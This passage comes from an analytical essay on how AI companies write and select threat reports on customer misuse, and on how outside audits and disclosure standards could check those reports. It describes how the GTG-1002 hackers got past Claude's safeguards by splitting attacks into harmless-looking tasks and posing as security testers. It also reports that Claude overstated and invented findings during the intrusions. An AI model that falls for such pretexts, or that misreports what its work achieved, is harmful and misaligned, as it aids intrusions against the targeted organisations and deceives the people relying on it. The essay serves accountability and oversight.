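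The counts fit this prediction. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society, and only 22 made them the main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware. When the commercial reports attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres named those three in six of 17, and also covered governments such as Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

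The researchers acknowledged that these counts alone could not confirm bias, partly because independent centres choose their cases too. They therefore also looked at how companies covered individual attackers, including APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence. The security company SecureWorks had found that civil society made up 36% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, but only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society. This comparison is more convincing than the overall counts because it concerns a single attacker, although the reports covered different campaigns.

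AI companies probably don't share all of this bias. They find cases in their own users' conversations, so they can learn about an attack on a dissident who couldn't afford to be a customer. Anthropic's September 2026 report has a section on surveillance, with cases that include commercial spyware vendors. The focus on American adversaries could carry over more easily, though differences in detection could also produce it without any commercial motive, as in the example of company A. The AI companies also report some cases from countries that aren't American adversaries. Google's February tracker mentioned propagandists from Saudi Arabia, and one of the five campaigns in OpenAI's May 2024 report came from a company in Israel.

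### Reports that seem to go against the companies' interests

Defenders of the companies can point out that many reports make their products look bad. In one case from September, Anthropic described criminals who used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations. On Jones's argument, however, the report also advertises how capable the agents are.

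Admissions that make a model look poorly guarded are better evidence of candour than those that make it look powerful. Anthropic made two of the first kind in its September report, about the gaps in its biological filter and about the covert research platform that outlasted its bans. Either seems unlikely to help sales. Anthropic also said that its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, were not involved in any of the misuse apart from one distillation case. That could well be true, but it would also reassure customers considering those models.

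The order of the cases is weaker evidence. Anthropic opened the September report with the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, also put that group first in its coverage. This counts against the idea that Anthropic always puts China first. But leading with Russia did not hurt the company's position in the debate over chips, and the report still had a separate chapter on distillation.

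OpenAI did not single out China in May 2024 either. Besides the Israeli campaign, its report covered two from Russia, one from Iran and one from China. The report predates the dispute over distillation, though, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's choices since then. Critics could also answer that Russia and Iran suit the company's later message about "democratic AI" as well as China does. But that version of the charge would fit almost any operation run from an authoritarian state, so OpenAI's choice among such cases could hardly ever be evidence against the charge.

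## Who can check the reports, and proposals for audited disclosure

A company's motives would matter less if outsiders could check its cases. The best-known dispute over this concerns Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the November report on a group the company calls GTG-1002.

### The GTG-1002 dispute

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The hackers had built a framework that split their attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and passed these to Claude Code. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused targets with breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign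 still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't publish the underlying counts. The percentage also depends on what counts as work. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share in these examples would be between 86% and 99%. Including the time spent building the framework would lower the share, perhaps by a lot. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that humans built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system.

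Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that its techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic had already conceded much of the point about techniques by writing that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. It claimed the novelty was that an AI model had operated them. But Beaumont was right that the report gave defenders nothing to search for. The technology news site The Stack collected similar complaints, including one from the security specialist djnn, who said such reports normally contain domains, file fingerprints, phishing addresses, dates and the names of tools. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators alongside its own claim that a China-linked group was using language models.

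Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta released open-weight models, so it too had a stake in that argument.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Without them, Easterly wrote, nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well. Anthropic did disclose that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, but it didn't say how often this happened.

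Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to release them publicly. He also gave CyberScoop some of the evidence for the attribution, which the report had left out. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese state hackers, its targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and it mostly worked from nine to six, with weekends off.

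Private sharing may well have helped the organisations that received the indicators. A public announcement by one of them that it had found a match would also have helped the public debate, but CyberScoop quoted no such recipient. Anthropic was more open in its September 2026 report, which includes a section of indicators for the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, names the group's malware, and prints a domain that a French-speaking criminal used to imitate the national police.

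### What each check can establish

The easiest way to check a report is to look for its indicators. If a defender finds a listed domain in its own network logs, it has evidence that the infrastructure was real and that someone on its network had contact with it, but it learns little about whether AI was involved. Fingerprints of GTG-1002's tools would have been of limited use, because legitimate security testers run the same open-source programs. Indicators also go out of date. GTG-20006 had its agents rebuild any malware that security products detected, so a fingerprint of one version might not match the next.

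A second organisation can confirm more if it has its own data. When Unit 42 investigated the hacker who had used DeepSeek's model, it found that the hacker had also given Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, full access to folders for developing exploits. But the hacker had switched off local storage of responses, so Unit 42 recovered no chat logs and couldn't verify what Codex had done. OpenAI had its own records, so it could report the refusals and the disabled account.

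Two organisations with separate evidence agree that the hacker probably tried to use OpenAI's models, but their evidence doesn't settle whether the models ever helped. Unit 42 called the correlation between the folders and the successful attacks "notable", while the evidence that the models refused is OpenAI's own statement, and refusals reflect well on the company.

Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 has weaker support of this kind. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, and set up fake prompts there to deliver malware. Anthropic noted that Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. This suggests that the technique was real and that another company had seen it. It doesn't confirm that AI agents ran the operation, because the evidence for that is in Anthropic's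 logs.

Neither check can show how a company chose its cases. Every case in a report could pass both checks even if the company left out cases that didn't suit it. To test for this, an auditor would need access to the company's internal records, including those of unpublished cases.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company closes 200 investigations in a year, 60 of them (30%) into Chinese operations. It publishes 20 cases, of which 14 (70%) are Chinese. A random selection would include about six. The auditor could check whether the company picked the most serious cases. If 26 of the 40 most serious investigations (65%) were Chinese, severity would explain most of the gap. If only 12 of the 40 (30%) were Chinese, the company would have to give some other reason, and the auditor could look for it in drafts and emails.

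Misuse that the company failed to detect is harder to audit. If one conversation in 100,000 involved serious misuse, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would usually contain none. An auditor would do better to sample conversations that the filters had scored just below the threshold for review, or to set up test accounts that imitate known attackers and count how many the company catches. Neither method would reveal misuse of other companies' models.

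### Proposals and legal duties

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for this kind of access. It calls for independent experts to verify AI companies' safety and security claims using non-public information, such as internal records and interviews with staff. It defines four levels of assurance. AAL-1, the lowest, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, gives the auditor more access and relies less on the company's statements. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

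The paper also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry. Companies and auditors could publish a redacted version of each audit, while the company's board would receive the full version. Several of the paper's 40-odd contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they too have an interest in what they recommend.

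These audits would cover four kinds of risk, including deliberate misuse, so they could examine ordinary crime by customers. But their main purpose is to check whether a company's safeguards work as it claims. An auditor could conclude that they do without asking whether the cases in a threat report were typical.

Under the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), members would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would look for recurring failures. An industry alliance published the draft on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to the confidential system NASA uses to collect reports of aviation safety problems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to legal and security constraints.

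SAFE might cover a case like GTG-1002, in which hackers used prompts to get around a model's safeguards. It is less clear that SAFE would cover a fraudster who used a chatbot to translate messages, since this can happen without any system failing. The exchange would also receive incidents one at a time, without the totals needed to judge whether they were typical. Cybersecurity Dive noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance.

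Existing laws mainly require reports of catastrophic harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They also include some cases of stolen model files, loss of control, and deception by a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline but also focuses on catastrophic harm. Romance scams and minor propaganda campaigns fall far below these thresholds, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that GTG-1002 would have reached them.

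The EU's AI Act defines reportable incidents more broadly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hack that shut down a hospital could qualify, and perhaps a large theft of personal data could too. Misuse by an account that the company banned before any confirmed harm occurred probably would not. The reports also go to officials rather than the public, so they would do little to help readers judge a threat report.

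### Outside assessors

Some outsiders already have access to internal records. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

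METR's work shows what such access can reveal about framing. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, but that the company also thought it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate by Anthropic's central estimate, but it gave a more reassuring impression than the private one. Someone comparing a threat report with its drafts could look for the same kind of gap. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models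 posed a low catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The same work also shows how redaction limits an audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full text, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, 4 December, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

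OpenAI has given narrower access to Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes work on alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control.

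Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception by models, and will take no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce will report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused.

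OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In those voluntary commitments, made in September 2026, companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

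METR's two November assessments concern automated research, and Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave. None of this work tests how a company selects cases of customer misuse. Auditors working under the accord could test this, but only if their contracts give them access to the records and the right to publish what they find.

### What an audited misuse report would need

An auditor also needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that people were talking about auditing even though companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. Cotra was writing about losing control of AI, but the problem is similar for misuse. An auditor can do little to verify that a report contains a company's "most notable" cases unless the company has explained what makes a case notable.

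None of the laws, proposals or pilots described above prescribes what a public report on customers' misuse must contain. Transluce will use a standard called AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work, but that concerns the evaluator's access and independence. The gaps in the existing threat reports suggest six things that a standard for them should require:

| What the company would publish | What readers could learn from it |
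|---|---|
| Accounts banned, by type of misuse | How the published cases compare with everything the company acted on |
| How it found each case: automated filter, staff search or outside tip | Whether a trend might come from changes in detection |
| Numbers of cases investigated and published | How much the company left out |
| Its rule for choosing cases | Whether to read the cases as typical or exceptional, and whether two reports are comparable |
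| Dates of detection, completed investigation and publication | Whether it may have held a case back for a convenient moment |
| Related lobbying, products and legal disputes | Where its interests might have affected the framing |

Companies already publish some of this for individual cases. Anthropic's dates for GTG-1002 show that it published its report about seven weeks after its ten-day investigation ended. It gave no detection dates for the Chinese distillation campaigns, where timing was more contentious. Its study of 832 banned accounts didn't include the total number of accounts the company had banned.

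An auditor would have to check the figures against internal records. A company could make its published cases look representative by leaving awkward investigations off its list of investigations. To catch this, the auditor could check that each significant ban in the log of banned accounts has an entry in that list.

Most of the figures are totals, which limits the privacy problem. Small categories could still identify people. For example, a table with one surveillance case in Mali would point to a particular consultant. Companies could merge such categories in the published figures and show the auditor the details in confidence. The auditor would have little to examine when a customer has paid for a service that keeps no record of its requests, so the company should state how much of its traffic goes through such services.

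Companies also have good reason not to explain their detection methods to attackers, but an attacker would learn very little from a label such as "automated filter" or "outside tip", especially months after the company has banned the account. If the label would expose an informant, the company could withhold it for that case and include it only in the annual total. Companies can also delay publication to protect a live investigation. Under the standard, they would disclose the length of the delay and let the auditor examine the reason.

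Comparing companies would be difficult at first. OpenAI has counted "networks" while Anthropic has counted accounts, and one network can use dozens of accounts. Common definitions would help, but the figures would have much of their value without them. A reader needs only Anthropic's figures, for example, to find out whether Anthropic's cases are typical of its bans. A company that changed its definitions could publish one year's numbers under both the old and the new ones.

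A harder problem is that publishing totals could reward companies for detecting less. If journalists treat a high number of bans as a sign of a dangerous product, the company that searches least will look safest. Publishing the share of cases that came from outside tips would help a little, since a high share may mean that the company's own detection is weak. Test accounts would help more, because a company that banned few users and missed most of the auditor's simulated attackers could hardly claim that its low total showed its product was safe. Companies could still tune their filters to the tests, so the auditor would have to keep changing the tests.

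A reporting standard for providers could not count what people do with open-weight models on their own machines, but it could cover companies that host such models for others, since their servers handle the requests. DeepSeek's hosted service could have supplied the same kinds of figures as OpenAI or Anthropic for the campaign that Unit 42 found. To study private use, researchers would still depend on leaked files, seized computers and traces left on victims' networks.
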